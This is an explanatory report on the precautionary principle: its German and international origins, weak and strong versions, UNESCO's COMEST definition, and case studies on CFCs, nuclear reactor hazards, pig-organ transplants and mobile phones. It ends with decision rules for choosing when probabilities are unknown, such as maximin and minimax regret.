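# The precautionary principle: governing new technologies, its use in nuclear safety regulation, and its lessons for advanced AI

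## Background: uncertain harm, the origin of the principle, and how a reactor can do harm

The precautionary principle is the idea that action against a serious, plausible harm should not wait for scientific certainty. It took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and governments have since written it into environmental treaties and into European law on chemicals, food, pesticides and genetically modified organisms. Nuclear regulators had to decide how to act on serious but uncertain harms before the principle had an English name, and governments now face the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

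A new technology might do grave harm, but nobody can say how likely that is, and proof may come only once the damage has occurred. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-documented case. Manufacturers had used these gases in refrigerators since the 1930s, and later in spray cans. In 1974, scientists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Some countries began to restrict CFCs in 1977, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, followed in 1987. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, counts this among the cases where governments did apply precaution to some degree, but the treaty still came thirteen years after the warning.

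The case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) suggest one reason for such delays. The costs of preventive action are usually tangible and short-term, and it is clear who pays them. The harm from failing to act comes later and falls on people whom nobody can yet identify, so waiting often looks less expensive to a minister comparing the two.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

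In ordinary speech, "uncertainty" covers several states of knowledge that call for different responses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the definitions decision theorists use for three of them. Decision-makers face risk when they know the possible outcomes of an action and can put a probability on each. They face uncertainty when they know the outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. They face ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* traces the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*.

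The European Environment Agency gave a dated example of each. It classed asbestos as a risk since 1965, because researchers knew which diseases it caused and could estimate how often. It classed antibiotics in animal feed as an uncertainty since 1969, because scientists knew that the practice could breed resistance in the bacteria that infect people but not how probable this was. CFCs before 1974 were an example of ignorance, because nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible harm. Another was the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, before 1959. The category therefore depends on what people know at the time, and a substance can move from one category to another as research proceeds.

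When a risk is known, a regulator can act on its cause, for example by eliminating exposure to asbestos dust. Under uncertainty, the regulator can still reduce exposure to a suspected cause. Under ignorance, there is no suspected cause to act on, so the agency suggests indirect measures: long-term monitoring, using a variety of technologies so that society does not depend on one, and watching for general warning signs such as a chemical's persistence in the environment. Persistence would have been a warning sign for CFCs, because the stability that made them good refrigerants also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

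The agency used "precaution" only for ignorance and called the middle case "precautionary prevention". This report follows the simpler usage of most legal writing, in which prevention is action against harms whose causes and probabilities are known well enough to estimate, and precaution is action against all other possible harms.

Regulators also face a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people have invested in the technology and formed habits around it, so change is slow and expensive. This Collingridge dilemma is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, although regulators still have to decide which early fears to take seriously.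 Collingridge's remedy was to favour flexible technologies, introduced in small steps, so that people discover mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

### From German clean-air policy to Rio

The German word for precaution, *Vorsorge*, also means foresight, or making provision for the future. Both senses were present in the West German government's 1971 environment programme. According to *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* (von Koller, 2021), the government now wanted to prevent damage through *Vorsorge* and long-range planning, not only to identify and fight damage that had already happened. To support this, it wanted systematic research into every kind of pollution.

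The country's main clean-air law, the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, made the idea a legal duty. It requires operators of plants that need official approval to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 had already used the word "precaution" in a condition for licensing a reactor. In 1976 the government declared precaution a guiding principle of all its environmental policy, alongside cooperation and the polluter-pays principle.

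*Precautionary principle* (2021), an explanation by Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, shows most clearly what this added to existing law. Under the older principle of danger prevention, the state steps in when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution lets it step in earlier, on "plausible or serious indications" of a risk, before officials are convinced that the risk is real. Whoever causes the risk must then refute those indications. The state's response must be proportionate and can range from a demand for information to a ban.

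German proposals then brought the idea to the international conferences on the North Sea. In 1987 the ministers there accepted that they might have to control discharges of the most dangerous substances before a causal link had been established by "absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they went further and promised action even without scientific evidence that the emissions caused the effects. They confined this promise to substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, and those properties are themselves grounds for suspecting harm. Bourguignon quotes both declarations.

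The best-known wording of the principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States are to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities. If serious or irreversible damage threatens, they must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may still wait for other reasons, for example because the measure costs too much or the damage would be reversible. In the same year, the member states of the European Community wrote the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty without defining it.

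### Weak and strong versions

In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding text. According to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, they argued that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products got the benefit of the doubt, and when damage followed, the victims had to prove what had caused it.

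Their statement differs from Rio in almost every term. It applies to threats of harm to human health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. It says "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. It drops the condition that measures be cost-effective, but requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

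The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and who bears it matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a new solvent causes tumours in one animal study and none in two others. The solvent can be sold if the authorities must prove it harmful, but not if the manufacturer must prove it safe, because the studies prove neither.

Rio is the usual model for weak versions of the principle, and Wingspread for strong ones. Under weak versions, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection, but governments may decide whether to act. Under strong versions, governments must act on a plausible threat, and the proponent of an activity must show that it is safe. The definition that UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, COMEST, adopted in 2005 also makes action a duty.

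Many texts fall somewhere in between. Bourguignon distinguishes three readings. In the minimal reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction; in the median, it justifies action; and in the maximal, regulation must continue until someone proves there is no hazard. He also ranks the official texts by how much evidence they presuppose. He places Rio near the top, where proof is almost complete, and the 1990 North Sea declaration towards the bottom, where evidence is only starting to accumulate. That ranking is open to dispute, since the Rio text sets no minimum standard of evidence.

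Critics of strong versions of the principle usually object that nobody can ever prove an activity harmless, so a regulator who literally required such proof could forbid anything. Others object that weak versions are too obvious to need stating. The second objection is less convincing, because influential people have defended the position that weak versions reject. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris set up an ostensibly independent group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which argued that governments should not act against a suspected danger, including passive smoking, until they had full scientific proof.

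The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed official attempt to make the principle workable. It followed the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in which the European Court of Justice had upheld a ban on exports of British beef while the danger to people was still uncertain. The Commission said the principle should be invoked only when someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can but still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept, and the Commission allowed that the right answer may be to do nothing, to fund research or to warn the public.

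Any measure taken should be proportional to the level of protection a society has chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. It should be based on the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting. It should be open to review as the science develops, but it stays in force as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on the public. It may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

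The European Commission declined to follow Wingspread in reversing the burden of proof as a general rule. It pointed out that European law already reverses the burden for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell until they have shown scientifically that the products are safe. For other products, the authorities or the consumer may have to demonstrate the danger, and the Commission wanted any reversal decided case by case. A single legal system can therefore apply a strong version of the principle to medicines and a weak one to furniture. Nuclear power stations are treated like medicines in this respect, since an operator needs a licence before starting one up.

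### How a reactor can do harm

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which is used to generate electricity. Each atom that splits releases energy, a few neutrons that split other atoms, and two lighter fragments called fission products. Most fission products are radioactive, and they are the main source of danger in an accident. One of them, iodine-131, collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Another, caesium-137, takes about thirty years to lose half, so it can make land unusable for decades.

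Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power at the moment of shutdown, a little over 1 per cent an hour later, and roughly half a per cent after a day. A big reactor produces some 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown it still gives off about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away around 20 tonnes of water every hour. Operators have to keep replacing or cooling that water, which normally requires pumps and the electricity to run them.

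If cooling fails for long enough, the water level drops and the fuel overheats. The zirconium-alloy tubes around the fuel react with steam at high temperature, which produces more heat as well as hydrogen, an explosive gas. The tubes split, and eventually the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage. Whether it becomes a public disaster depends largely on the containment, a sealed, pressure-resistant structure of steel and concrete around the reactor. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 had no containment of this kind, and its fission products spread across Europe.

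All three states of knowledge occur in such a plant. Operators have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, so for single components they face risk. Core damage has happened too rarely for anyone to estimate its probability from the record alone. The next accident may follow a chain of events that no engineer has thought of.

The sievert is the unit for the dose of radiation a person receives. The dose is the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs exposed, so that one figure represents the likely biological harm. A sievert is a large dose, so most figures are in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert. On average people receive 2 to 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources, and a CT scan of the abdomen adds about 10. Four or five sieverts within a short time kill about half of those exposed if they get no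 medical treatment. The effect of a few extra millisieverts is far harder to establish, because any additional cancers would appear years later, among a much larger number with other causes.

The operator, usually an electricity company, holds the licence, runs the plant and is primarily responsible for preventing these harms. A national regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States or the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain, sets safety requirements, grants or refuses licences, inspects plants and can order them to shut down. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, publishes safety standards and sends teams of experts to countries that invite them. Its inspectors have treaty powers to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the agency cannot license a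 reactor or close an unsafe one.

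## What the 2005 UNESCO report requires

The Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement and the European Commission each define the precautionary principle differently. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites a count of at least 19 definitions. UNESCO's commission COMEST set up an expert group to help clarify what the principle means, and adopted the group's report at a meeting in Bangkok in March 2005.

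The group's working definition covers cases in which "human activities may lead to morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". In such cases "actions shall be taken" to avoid or lessen the harm, but the wording leaves open who must take them.

### The terms of the definition

The South African philosopher Johan Hattingh, in *Ethical implications of scientific uncertainty in the context of climate change*, reproduces the notes that explain each term. He was a member of COMEST. Harm to people or the environment is morally unacceptable if it fits any one of four descriptions:

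- it threatens human life or health;
- it is serious and effectively irreversible;
- it is unfair to people alive now or to future generations;
- someone imposes it without properly considering the human rights of those affected.

The Rio Declaration already covered serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The clauses on fairness and rights go further, because they concern who suffers the harm and whether anyone consulted them. A fairly small harm could qualify if, for example, a company exposed a village to it without telling the residents. *Application of Fraser's "Practical" Ethic in Veterinary Practice* points out that the definition does not explicitly consider animal welfare.

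The phrase "morally unacceptable" is open to interpretation. Von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, argues that words such as "serious" and "significant" are no use in public policy because they only start a new dispute about how serious or significant an effect has to be. He proposes asking instead whether the effect breaches the level of protection that a government has chosen. But he concedes that governments rarely quantify that level, so his test also leaves much open to dispute. Under COMEST's clause on rights, an inspector can at least check whether the people at risk had accurate information and a say.

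The uncertainty may be about cause and effect, or about how far the harm could extend. It can arise from missing data, competing models of how a system works, or the unpredictability of the system itself. More research helps with the first two but may not help much with the third, which Hattingh illustrates with political systems and the chaotic parts of complex systems.

COMEST defines actions as interventions made before the harm occurs. They should be proportional to the seriousness of the potential harm. Whoever chooses them should consider their good and bad consequences and the moral implications of doing nothing, and should include the people concerned in the choice. Scientific analysis then continues, so that a government can tighten or lift the measure as the evidence changes. According to the OECD's summary, a measure may make the harm less likely, or easier to control if it happens.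 Waiting can be part of a precautionary response only when combined with active monitoring.

### Plausible harm and probable harm

A harm is plausible if a scientifically defensible hypothesis supports it, even if no one can say how likely the hypothesis is to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausibility from likelihood. A hypothesis may be plausible because it fits with established knowledge, explains a lot, or resembles something that has happened before. Resnik adds that people can accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen.

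Van der Sluijs and Turkenburg (2006), in *Climate change and the Precautionary Principle*, give the example of a shutdown of the ocean currents that carry heat to north-western Europe. These currents depend on cold, salty water sinking in the North Atlantic. Rain and meltwater dilute the surface water, and past some threshold it would stop sinking. Geological evidence shows that the circulation has shifted abruptly several times, and simplified models of the Earth system produced a shutdown under plausible levels of greenhouse gases. One study with a British climate model suggested that a complete shutdown might cool the United Kingdom by 3 to 5°C within a decade. But nobody knew where the threshold lay, and the full-scale climate models of the time showed the currents weakening without stopping, so scientists could not give a probability for a shutdown.

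Bourguignon reproduces a scale on which "plausible, supported by some evidence" corresponds to a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. This fits poorly with COMEST's definition, which is meant for cases where nobody can estimate the probability. A 10 per cent threshold would also be very high for catastrophes, since few people would ignore a 5 per cent chance of losing a city.

### Five conditions, and the case of pig organs

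COMEST also listed five conditions, which Hattingh quotes, for applying the principle. The scientific uncertainty must be considerable. Scenarios or models of harm must exist that rest on scientifically plausible reasoning. Research must be unable to reduce the uncertainty in the short term. The potential harm must be serious, irreversible or otherwise morally unacceptable. Finally, action must be needed now because effective counteraction would be significantly more difficult or costly later.

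This list is narrower than the definition, which applies regardless of how soon research could settle the question or whether delay would make matters worse. Suppose a food additive might damage the liver after decades of consumption, and a two-year study could show whether it does. The harm is plausible, uncertain and a threat to health, so it meets the definition. But the study would soon reduce the uncertainty and waiting would do little harm, so under the five conditions a government could reasonably wait for the results before acting.

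Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, was still an open question when COMEST's experts were writing. Surgeons hoped that pigs could supply hearts and kidneys for patients who would otherwise die waiting for a human donor. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Xenotransplantation* (1998), thought it conceivable that a virus could pass from the organ to the patient and then to other people. Scientists did not understand the process well enough to estimate the risk.

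The main concern was porcine endogenous retroviruses, whose genes are part of the pig's own DNA. They do not harm pigs, but nobody knew how they would behave in a human body, especially if they mutated. The worry had some basis, because HIV had reached people from other primates. Laboratory experiments could not settle the question, because no one could be sure that they resembled a living patient with a weakened immune system. Transplanting pig organs into patients would not give a quick answer either, because a virus might stay harmless for years, and doctors would not know how long to keep testing before calling a patient safe.

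The harm could be grave, and it could fall on people who had never agreed to the risk, so COMEST's clause on rights applies as well as its clause on life and health. Delay would also make the harm harder to control. An infection with a long silent period could spread widely before anyone noticed, and it would then be too late to contain it among a few patients. All five conditions therefore seem to hold.

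More than one precautionary response to xenotransplantation was possible. The Italian national bioethics committee's *Opinion on the proposal for a moratorium on human xenotransplantation clinical trials* backed a halt to experiments on people, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had proposed. The Council of Europe's later Recommendation on Xenotransplantation was less strict, saying that no member state should permit such transplants unless it had regulations for them. Other options were to proceed in small steps or to limit the operations to a few closely monitored patients. A moratorium gives the strongest protection, but it denies treatment to patients who might have benefited, and it works poorly if other countries carry on, because viruses cross borders. Close monitoring lets the research continue, but it may restrict the freedom of patients and their families for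 years.

Events since then illustrate why COMEST wanted measures kept under review. Scientists have learned to disable the retroviruses in pigs by editing the pigs' genes, which has reduced one of the main uncertainties. A permanent ban imposed in 2005 would have stayed in place despite this progress. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave a dying man a heart from a genetically modified pig. He lived for two months, and his doctors found a different pig virus in him, a cytomegalovirus that screening of the donor animal had missed. A regulator who had stopped looking for viruses once the retroviruses were dealt with would have been unprepared for it. In 2025 the American drug regulator allowed the first formal trials of pig kidneys.

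### Where precaution ends and prevention begins

COMEST reserved the principle for what it called "unquantifiable scientific uncertainty". If the risk can be quantified and a society has decided how much protection it wants, ordinary prevention is enough. Von Schomberg makes the same distinction.

Prevention applies when the odds of harm are known, even if the harm itself is uncertain, and precaution applies when the odds are in doubt. If engineers have good evidence that a certain type of dam fails once in a thousand years of operation, strengthening such a dam is prevention, even though nobody knows whether it will fail this year. The size of the risk doesn't affect the classification, so a tiny but well-measured chance of disaster still falls under prevention.

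The principle is hard to apply when someone has calculated a probability that others don't trust. Van der Sluijs and Turkenburg mention eight studies that each produced a full set of probabilities for how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The central estimates ranged from 2 to 6°C, and the upper estimates, which warming had only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, ranged from roughly 5 to 9°C. Anyone could pick one study and declare the risk quantified. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* reports a related criticism, that it is unclear whether the principle applies only when there are no probabilities or also when the probabilities rest on weak evidence.

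The second reading makes more sense, because if any number could exempt a case from the principle, a company could avoid precaution by commissioning a bad estimate. But whether a number is credible is a matter of judgement, and the OECD quotes a European Commission warning that there is no sharp line between precaution and prevention, because science always contains some doubt.

Hattingh warns that people with a stake in the outcome can play uncertainty down to promote a favoured policy, or exaggerate it to delay action or get a technology banned. He recommends a healthy scepticism towards very strong claims that an activity is either dangerous or safe.

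### Ignorance, proof and zero risk

Hattingh also presents the principle as a moral responsibility. Scientists and decision-makers have a duty to overcome ignorance by acknowledging what they do not know, doing something about it, and telling the public. On this view, not knowing is no excuse for someone who could have found out. Moral philosophers call such ignorance culpable. An example is a manufacturer that declines to run an affordable safety test and later pleads that nobody knew of the danger.

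The legal burden of proof can encourage such ignorance. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid studying it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the point to the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. Requiring makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it gives them a strong reason to test it.

Unlike the Wingspread statement, COMEST's definition does not assign the burden of proof. In practice, its plausibility requirement splits the burden, because those who raise the alarm must offer a scientifically defensible hypothesis before it is reasonable to ask the proponent for evidence of safety. Arcuri recommends sharing the burden similarly. European law on genetically modified organisms places more of the burden on the proponent. Von Schomberg notes that it treats all such organisms as potentially hazardous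 from the start and requires each applicant to demonstrate safety.

COMEST did not expect anyone to demonstrate perfect safety. In a passage quoted in *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* (Dolan and Rowley, 2009), it rejects "zero risks" as the basis of the principle and aims for "lower or more acceptable risks". It describes the principle as a rational decision rule based in ethics, but admits that the principle is "not a decision algorithm" and cannot guarantee consistency between cases, so two governments could follow COMEST faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same pig organs.

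A committee of the Health Council of the Netherlands went further in *Prudent precaution* (2008) and declined to call the precautionary principle a decision rule. It considered the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and found it useful only if there is little to gain and a great deal to lose. Its example was a mercury-containing preservative in vaccines. If parents stopped vaccinating their children for fear of possible nerve damage, more children would catch infectious diseases. The committee therefore saw no alternative to weighing the known and suspected effects of each option case by case.

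### Is plausibility a strict enough test?

A test of plausibility should keep out fears that have no scientific basis. According to the OECD's summary, the principle is not intended for hypothetical effects or imaginary risks. But COMEST set no minimum amount of evidence, and a competent scientist can propose a defensible mechanism for a great many harms.

Informed people can disagree widely about whether a technology warrants precaution, as they have over mobile phones. In 2000 a British expert group under Sir William Stewart concluded that, on balance, the evidence did not suggest that radio waves below the exposure guidelines harm the general population. The group still recommended a precautionary approach, because some studies had found biological effects at those levels and it said it could not call exposure totally without potential harm. Dolan and Rowley, who worked for mobile phone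 industry trade bodies, reply that phones do not cross COMEST's threshold, because there is no reliable evidence of a hazard and no convincing theory of how one would arise. They have a clear interest in the outcome, but they also have a point about the reasoning, since a biological effect is not necessarily damage and nothing could meet a standard of being "totally" without potential harm.

In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic", on limited evidence, and in 2024 a review commissioned by the WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The plausibility of a harm can rise and fall like this for decades, so it matters who judges it and by what standard.

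The Dutch committee suggested that an effect is generally plausible if at least some recognised experts in the field are concerned about it. This test is easy to apply but lenient, since a few dissenters can be found on most subjects. The Health Council did more than count worried scientists when it considered phones. In a separate report the same year, it dismissed the *BioInitiative Report*, which argued for far stricter limits on electromagnetic fields, for using scientific data selectively. The quality of the experts' reasoning evidently has to count as well as their number.

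COMEST's notes on action, which apply once a harm passes the test, matter even more than the test itself. They require decision-makers to consider the good a measure would prevent. In 2024 a Philippine court stopped the commercial growing of an insect-resistant aubergine and of Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, the raw material for vitamin A. Philippine court rules define the precautionary principle in almost the same words as COMEST. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), an opinion piece on a website that favours crop biotechnology, objects that plausible harm was enough to stop both crops, whatever the research showed about their benefits. If that account is right, the court applied only half of what COMEST asked for, because it did not consider benefits such as fewer children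 with vitamin A deficiency.

A stricter test would also have drawbacks. *The Implementation of the Precautionary Principle in Nuclear Safety Regulation* (Yin and Zou, 2021) sets COMEST's text beside the 1996 protocol on dumping waste at sea, which applies when there is reason to believe that waste is "likely to cause harm". The 1974 warning about CFCs was plausible from the start, but a government that required evidence that harm was likely could have waited years longer to act on it. The European Environment Agency complains in *More or less precaution?* that some scientists already require very strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another.

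Plausibility is therefore enough to justify investigation, monitoring or inexpensive precautions, but not enough to justify a ban by itself. COMEST's text does not make this clear, because it ties the strength of the response to the seriousness of the harm without mentioning the strength of the evidence. Taken literally, the text would call for the same measures against a catastrophe whether the case for it was barely defensible or well supported.

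The economist Alan Randall's version of the principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the missing term. It calls for a sufficiently potent remedy when there is strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat, and each of these three thresholds can be set in light of the other two. Randall would also accept weaker evidence of a threat when the remedy is likely to produce more knowledge. A small transplant trial with lifelong monitoring has that advantage over a moratorium, provided the monitoring can catch an infection before it spreads.

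## How to decide when the probabilities are unknown

Restricting a technology can also do harm. A regulator that demands years of trials before approving a drug protects patients from bad drugs, but some people will die waiting for a good one. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, based an influential objection to strong versions of the principle on this fact. If a rule forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, since any of them might cause such harm. He objects that such a rule gives no guidance, which is worse than being too strict.

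Sunstein describes several ways a precaution can backfire. It can deprive people of benefits, as with the delayed drug. It can also push them towards a substitute that has its own dangers. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. If a water company closes because it cannot afford to remove arsenic, its customers may turn to private wells that contain even more. The expense of a precaution may also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites two estimates, one death per $7.25 million of regulatory spending and one per $15 million, though he endorses neither.

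People nevertheless feel that the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks. They weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, trust nature more than new technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. He does not object to weak versions of the principle. He wants the response to get stronger as the evidence does, from further research to public warnings to legal controls.

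Alan Randall disputes the charge that the precautionary principle always contradicts itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the charge depends on two hidden assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are about equal. His reply works against this charge, because most official texts require a serious harm and the two dangers are often very unequal. But a regulator still needs a way to compare them, especially when nobody knows the probabilities.

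### A one per cent threshold

Suppose a new technology will bring a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 1,000 if it is harmful. The units could be billions of dollars or thousands of lives. A ban brings neither, so its value is 0. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected value of permitting the technology is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*. This is positive only when *p* is below 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

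A cautious society might set its threshold lower. Sunstein points out that most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People buy insurance for the same reason.

The example can also include Sunstein's substitute risks. Suppose a ban would drive people to an alternative with its own chance, *q*, of causing a loss of 1,000. Permitting the technology is then better unless *p* exceeds *q* by more than about one percentage point. The regulator is no longer paralysed, because it is comparing two dangers instead of trying to avoid both. But the comparison requires figures for *p* and *q*, and nobody has them in the cases for which COMEST wrote its definition. The rest of this section assumes that *p* might be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, and that no available evidence can show which.

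Another limitation of expected value is that it suits someone who will face many similar gambles and can make up the losses later, which is impossible after extinction. A 1 per cent annual chance of ruin becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would therefore reserve the principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. In those cases, an activity's proponents would have to show near-certain safety. Few activities qualify, so this avoids much of the paralysis, but it leaves out most of the harms that regulators deal with, including a loss of 1,000 that a society could survive.

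### Choosing the best worst case

The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, needs no probabilities. Permitting the technology could lead to a loss of 1,000, while banning it would lead to no loss, so maximin favours the ban.

Maximin would favour the ban just as firmly if the possible gain were 10 million, because it compares only the worst result of each option. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 15 to raise the worst result from 5 to 6. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule.

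The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to confine maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- nobody knows the probabilities, or the available estimates are very unreliable;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
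- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

In the example, the first condition holds by assumption, and the third holds if a loss of 1,000 is intolerable. The second depends on what the gain is. If it is a slightly better cosmetic, people can easily do without it, and Gardiner's rule supports a ban. If it is a vaccine that would save thousands of children, people care a great deal about it, so the second condition fails and the rule does not apply. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable in itself, and it would not be if a ban left people in an epidemic.

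The fourth condition is the least controversial. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that scholars on all sides seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm rather than a far-fetched one. They agree much less about where to draw that line. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions in the standard cases, and expresses doubt that any single formula could capture precaution.

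The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that maximin is unnecessary even where Gardiner's conditions hold. A regulator with no information could treat harm and safety as equally likely and calculate expected value as usual. Permitting the technology would then have an expected value of −495, so the regulator would ban it without using maximin. But treating the outcomes as equally likely assigns disaster a 50 per cent chance, which no evidence supports. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this sort of mistake the tuxedo fallacy, because it treats the world like a casino with known odds.

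Minimax regret is a rival rule that gives more weight to lost benefits. An option's regret is the difference between what it yields and the most that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Permitting the technology has a regret of 1,000 if it is harmful, and banning it has a regret of 10 if it is harmless. The regulator chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again the ban. But if the gain from a harmless technology were 2,000 instead of 10, the ban's maximum regret would be 2,000, so minimax regret would permit the technology while maximin would still forbid it.

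Hansson devised a case in which the two rules conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail because the lake is doomed. The treatment would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it isn't, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. The minimax regret choice is to treat the lake, because failing to save it when treatment would have worked gives a regret of 7, while treating it needlessly gives a regret of only 5. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly precautionary answer, since it avoids the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits. However, minimax regret requires a number for each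 outcome, whereas maximin requires only a ranking from best to worst.

### Disagreeing experts and unlisted outcomes

Scientists usually know something, even when they cannot agree on a probability. Henry and Henry (2002) tried to build this partial knowledge into the theory in *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, a working paper not published in a journal until 2026. According to Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"*, their distinctive contribution was to define scientific knowledge objectively, independently of what decision-makers want, and to formally define "non-precautionary". Without that independence, a minister who dislikes a technology could describe the science as more uncertain than it is.

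One way to use partial knowledge is to choose the option that all the experts favour, if there is one, and otherwise to follow the most pessimistic expert. Suppose one expert puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent and another at 0.5 per cent. Both figures are below the threshold, so both experts favour permitting the technology, and the rule permits it. If the second expert says 5 per cent instead, permitting it is worth about 9 on the first estimate and about −40 on the second, so the rule bans it. Unlike plain maximin, this rule lets reassuring evidence change the decision. But it also gives great power to whoever chooses the experts, because one extreme estimate is enough to decide the outcome.

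*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) identifies a further problem that arises when the experts expect to learn something before the final decision. A regulator may approve a plan today and then refuse to carry it out when the results arrive, even though the plan accounted for them. This can happen because the expert who is most pessimistic about the whole plan may not be the most pessimistic about what remains of it.

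Experts will fail to foresee some harms. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives these "unknown unknowns" a separate weight and considers how much worse the riskier option could be if they occur. The theory favours the safer option when the weighted loss from surprises exceeds the riskier option's weighted advantage in the foreseen cases. For example, if permitting a technology is better than banning it by 10 units in the foreseen cases, but worse by at least 1,000 units in a surprise, a weight of about 1 per cent on surprises is enough to favour the ban. The theory cannot supply that weight or a limit on how bad a surprise might be, so the regulator has to assume both. The theory also favours caution only if the surprises are likely to be bad.

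### The value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the regulator must decide once and for all. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied what changes when the decision can wait, using the example of whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the wilderness can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. If the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open.

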